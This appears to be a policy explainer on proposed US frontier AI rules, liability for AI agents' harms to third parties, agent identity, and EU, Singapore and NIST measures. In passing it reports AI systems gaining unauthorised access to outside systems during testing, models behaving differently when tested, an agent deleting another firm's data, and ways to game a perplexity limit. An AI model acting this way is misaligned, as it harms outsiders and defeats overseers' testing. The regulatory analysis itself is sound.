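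Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The American nuclear regulator already stations resident inspectors at power plants. An evaluator inside an AI company could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the developer's daily work, which matters because some models can distinguish between the two. The other two bills leave testing to independent organisations.

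Testing before internal use is important because several known incidents happened before release, too early for a rule that applied only at release to prevent them. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four cases during testing, and that Gemini hacked three companies while Google was testing it. Even a test before internal use can cause harm if its environment isn't sealed off from the internet, so evaluators would have to check that too.

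How well this works would depend on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for frontier AI rules, points out that a requirement to pass government tests is only as strong as CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch.

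If five developers each released six models a year, and each review took one team eight weeks, CAISI would need five teams working 48 weeks a year. That would be a small organisation by government standards, but the amount Anthropic pays its staff in shares would make recruiting harder.

### Limits on growth and the 18-month wait

The most unusual provision would let CAISI make developers set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit development inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which would restrict Anthropic's plan to automate its own research.

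Limiting how fast agents' capabilities grow requires a way to measure them. METR estimates that the length of tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If CAISI allowed only a fourfold increase a year, each doubling would have to take at least six months. But METR's estimates of task length are uncertain by more than a factor of two, so a developer and the regulator could easily disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so capabilities would continue to grow under a fixed limit on computing power.

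The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the Act became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If the trend METR reports continued, the length of the tasks agents can finish would double five times in 18 months, from a week of work now to more than seven months. Congress also has to pass the Act first. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it in the next one.

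Some delay is reasonable because CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators. Liability needs neither, so Congress could bring it into force sooner. The White House's SI Force has moved faster than Congress by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### An agent deletes another firm's data

The liability provision would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a retailer might tidy its product catalogue using an agent that also has a login to a supplier's stock system. The agent mistakes the supplier's order history for duplicate records and deletes it. The supplier spends $600,000 rebuilding the data and loses $1.4 million in sales. Under the provision, the developer of the agent's model would be responsible for the deletion.

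The supplier's contract with the retailer may help. Under contract law, the retailer is generally liable if it broke a promise, such as a promise not to alter the supplier's records, even if it was careful. But business contracts often limit compensation and exclude lost sales. If this one limits compensation to $250,000, the supplier bears the other $1.75 million. The supplier has no contract with the developer. The retailer does, but software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to roughly a year's fees.

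The supplier could also sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the retailer or the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. American judges sometimes define reasonable care with a formula:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a confirmation step before every deletion costs $20,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of this accident from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The step prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × $2 million, or $30,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is careless.

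This is difficult to prove against a developer, because the supplier would need to know how the developer tested the agent, and most developers publish little about their testing. A court could order the developer to hand over its records, but such lawsuits are expensive. If the supplier had a 30 per cent chance of winning and legal costs of $500,000, suing would make sense only for losses above about $1.67 million. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

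If an employee had deleted the records while doing the retailer's work, the retailer would normally be liable for the employee's negligence even if its managers had been careful. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so courts can't simply apply that rule to it. But since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

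| Legal route | Who would pay | What the supplier must show | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The retailer | A broken promise | Up to $250,000 in this example |
| Negligence | The retailer, the developer or both | Carelessness that caused a loss the law compensates | From nothing to $2 million |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer | An unintended action by its model that harmed the supplier | Up to $2 million, if the final text covers lost sales |

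The supplier would do best under the SAFE AI Act if the deletion counts as unintended. It clearly does if the agent misread its instructions, but less clearly if the retailer told the agent to delete everything older than a year and forgot that some of the records belonged to someone else. If the agent had deleted only the retailer's own data, there would be no third party, and the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

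Strict liability is liability that doesn't depend on carelessness, and it affects how developers behave as well as who wins in court. In the example, the developer's confirmation step still leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of the accident, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Under negligence law, the supplier bears that loss because nobody was careless. Strict liability shifts it to the developer, who then has a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have thought to require. The developer would also withdraw the agent from jobs that earn less than the harm they cause.

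A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to frontier developers while leaving existing claims in place. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. The bill would cancel contracts that force others to cover the developer's liability, since a developer could otherwise make a retailer pay.

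In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained their models and what the models are designed to do (VentureBeat, 2025). Disclosure would help buyers choose an agent, but it would not help a supplier who has to deal with a buyer's agent and had no say in choosing it.

### Identifying the agent that acted

All these claims assume that the supplier can find out whose agent deleted its data. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will often be the hardest part. They imagine a person who lets an assistant built on Claude improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT, and sends small open-source Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. A smart speaker and an outside mapping service are also involved. Three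 months later, the FBI reports that the home has been using a defence contractor's network.

By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. According to the logs, something that identified itself as a Claude agent authorised the connection, but nobody admits to running it. Each company insists that its system worked as it should. A court can't decide whether anyone was negligent until it knows which agent acted and who sent it, because what counts as reasonable care differs between a user who tapped "Yes" and a company that gave agents false information about which networks were public.

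Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean the link between an AI system's action and a responsible human. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers. Users and developers have a reason to avoid this link, because anyone who might be liable benefits when an agent is hard to trace. Only one product in the AI Agent Index signed its requests.

In the data-deletion example, the supplier's log would show the retailer's login, so the user is easy to find, but the developer may be harder to identify. If the retailer's agent ran on Claude but passed the clean-up to a Qwen agent, the supplier would have to show which model took the action before it could use the SAFE AI Act against a developer. Anthropic could blame the Qwen agent for the deletion, and Qwen's developer could blame Claude's instructions.

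Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would ease this problem by treating frontier models as products and allowing joint and several liability along the supply chain. Under that rule, the supplier could collect the full $2 million from any one company that a court found liable, and that company would have to recover the others' shares from them. The supplier would still need to show whose systems took part, but not how much of the blame each company bears.

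Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans liable won't be enough. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits a murder. The company may be at fault for hiring or supervising the employee badly, but it often couldn't have known about the crime in advance, whereas the employee could have chosen not to commit it. In their view, the law should likewise be able to penalise AI agents themselves. This requires "thick" identity, a way to divide AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, because a penalty aimed at the wrong unit wouldn't deter anything.

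One proposal would create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the AI system in charge could give other systems limited permissions, such as the right to spend $500 but not to borrow. Agents need computing power, which the A-corp would own, so the system in charge would have a reason to avoid fines and keep out agents with other goals. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money.

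The certificate would make contracts and payments much easier to trace. It would help less with accidents and crimes, because an agent can delete files or enter a network without showing a certificate. Website owners would have to refuse uncertified agents, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. An A-corp's owners could also leave it with too little money to pay its victims, which compulsory insurance would partly prevent.

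Penalties deter an agent only if its objective depends on future resources. A fine might do little to deter an agent like the one in Pinter's model, whose score on the unauthorised task didn't depend on the firm's income. Thin identity therefore deserves priority. It doesn't require a theory of agents' objectives, and every form of human liability depends on it.

### The EU, Singapore and NIST

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, is organised around models and intended uses. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Separate duties apply to AI systems meant for listed "high-risk" purposes, such as choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight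 possible, and organisations that use the systems must assign people to oversee them.

An agent fits this scheme awkwardly because its purpose changes with each request. The same product can tidy a catalogue and rank job applicants. If its developer sells it for general office work and a customer uses it for hiring, the customer can become legally responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. Tidying a catalogue isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk rules wouldn't require anyone to oversee the agent that deletes the supplier's data.

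An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under them, and they can claim for data only if they don't use it professionally, so the supplier couldn't claim compensation under these rules.

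In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance specifically for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit each agent's tools and access, decide who is responsible for it, require human approval at important points, test and monitor it, and train its users. A retailer that followed this advice would have given its agent permission to read the supplier's records but not to delete them. Of the rules discussed here, this framework is the most likely to have prevented the accident, but compliance is voluntary.

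NIST, the American standards institute that includes CAISI, is working on technical standards for agents. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents against attacks such as prompt injection, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST has also proposed work on how to identify agents and control what they may do, which could provide the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues want. Its standards are voluntary too, though companies can write them into contracts.

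| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Government tests, safety standards, incident reports, liability to third parties | Emergency orders almost at once after passage; most measures 18 months later |
| EU AI Act: models | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation; risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful | August 2025 |
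| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes or in regulated products | Risk management, logs, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; advice for organisations that deploy agents | Limited access, human approval, clear responsibility, monitoring | January 2026 |
| NIST's standards work | Nobody; voluntary standards | Security, identity and permissions for agents | Work began in early 2026 |

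Voluntary guidance can still influence lawsuits. A court deciding whether the retailer took reasonable care could ask why the retailer ignored well-known advice about limiting an agent's access. Singapore's framework and NIST's standards could therefore make negligence claims easier to prove, even though neither creates a right to sue.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

The leading developers have also proposed limits. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on these limits, which would change over time. A developer would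 have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50 and 12.5 per cent, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing at random between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure takes little computation and, unlike an exam, doesn't run out of difficult questions.

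Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, including what they gain from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning. They would spend more on training environments and build more capable agents under the same limit. Bengio also blames reinforcement learning for unwanted goals.

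Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. For example, a model that always gives the correct token a 90 per cent probability has a perplexity of about 1.1. If the developer adds software that lowers this probability to 50 per cent, the perplexity rises to 2, but the correct token still ranks first and the model's answers need not change. A regulator would have to test the model without that software and use the same text for every developer.

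Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits. That is too harsh if someone other than the developers judges the safeguards, but OpenAI's two principles don't specify such a judge. Anthropic's computing bills and OpenAI's losses would make both companies poor judges of their own safeguards. American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals can break it by agreeing to hold back their products, even with good motives.

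The SAFE AI Act would address both problems, since CAISI could set the limits and developers would be obeying a regulator. The limits could also combine measures such as task length, computing power and perplexity, which would be harder to game together than any one alone.

Developers' proposals for legislation have been weaker than their public statements. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies". Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker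 than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

### Would rules slow useful products or favour large firms?

Opponents of stricter rules argue that delay also harms people. OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. At the pace of improvement METR has measured, a two-month review would leave customers with agents that can handle tasks only about two-thirds as long as they could without the delay. If CAISI had too few staff, models would also have to wait for their reviews to start.

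This is a good argument for funding the regulator properly and setting deadlines for its decisions, but a weak one against testing. Buyers already waste money on agents they can't trust, and many pay people to check every result. If buyers trusted government tests, those tests could speed up adoption even if they delayed each new model by two months.

Strict liability raises a similar concern. In a commentary on a 2024 Californian bill, LawAI calls the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, but answers that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a product that does more good than harm should still be worth selling. It might not be, because a developer receives only part of the good. Suppose an agent does a job worth $100 to a customer, who pays $20 for it. If the job costs $10 to provide and causes $15 of expected harm to others, the developer would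 lose $5.

But the customer would still gain if the price rose to $30, so the developer can usually pass on the cost. A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise, and it can't control what people do with the model once they have downloaded it. A strict rule could therefore discourage developers from releasing powerful open models. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill limits this effect by exempting the developer when someone else has substantially altered the model.

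Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year would take 10 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 million, but only 0.01 per cent at one with $50 billion. Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a House draft from June 2026 covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. Most agent startups don't train frontier models, so the duties in such a bill would apply to their suppliers. A limit on growth at the frontier could also help smaller developers catch up.

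Startups could still pay indirectly, through higher token prices or contracts that make them cover a supplier's liability. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would ban such contracts, but it would not stop suppliers from raising prices. Exempting small firms also leaves a gap, because a company with little revenue can train or run a dangerous agent and is the least able to compensate a victim.

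Developers have also objected to following different rules in each state. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden them, as described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

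So far, the differences between state laws are manageable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer can reuse much of the same paperwork. Compliance would cost more if states set conflicting technical standards or liability rules, and small developers would struggle most to keep up.
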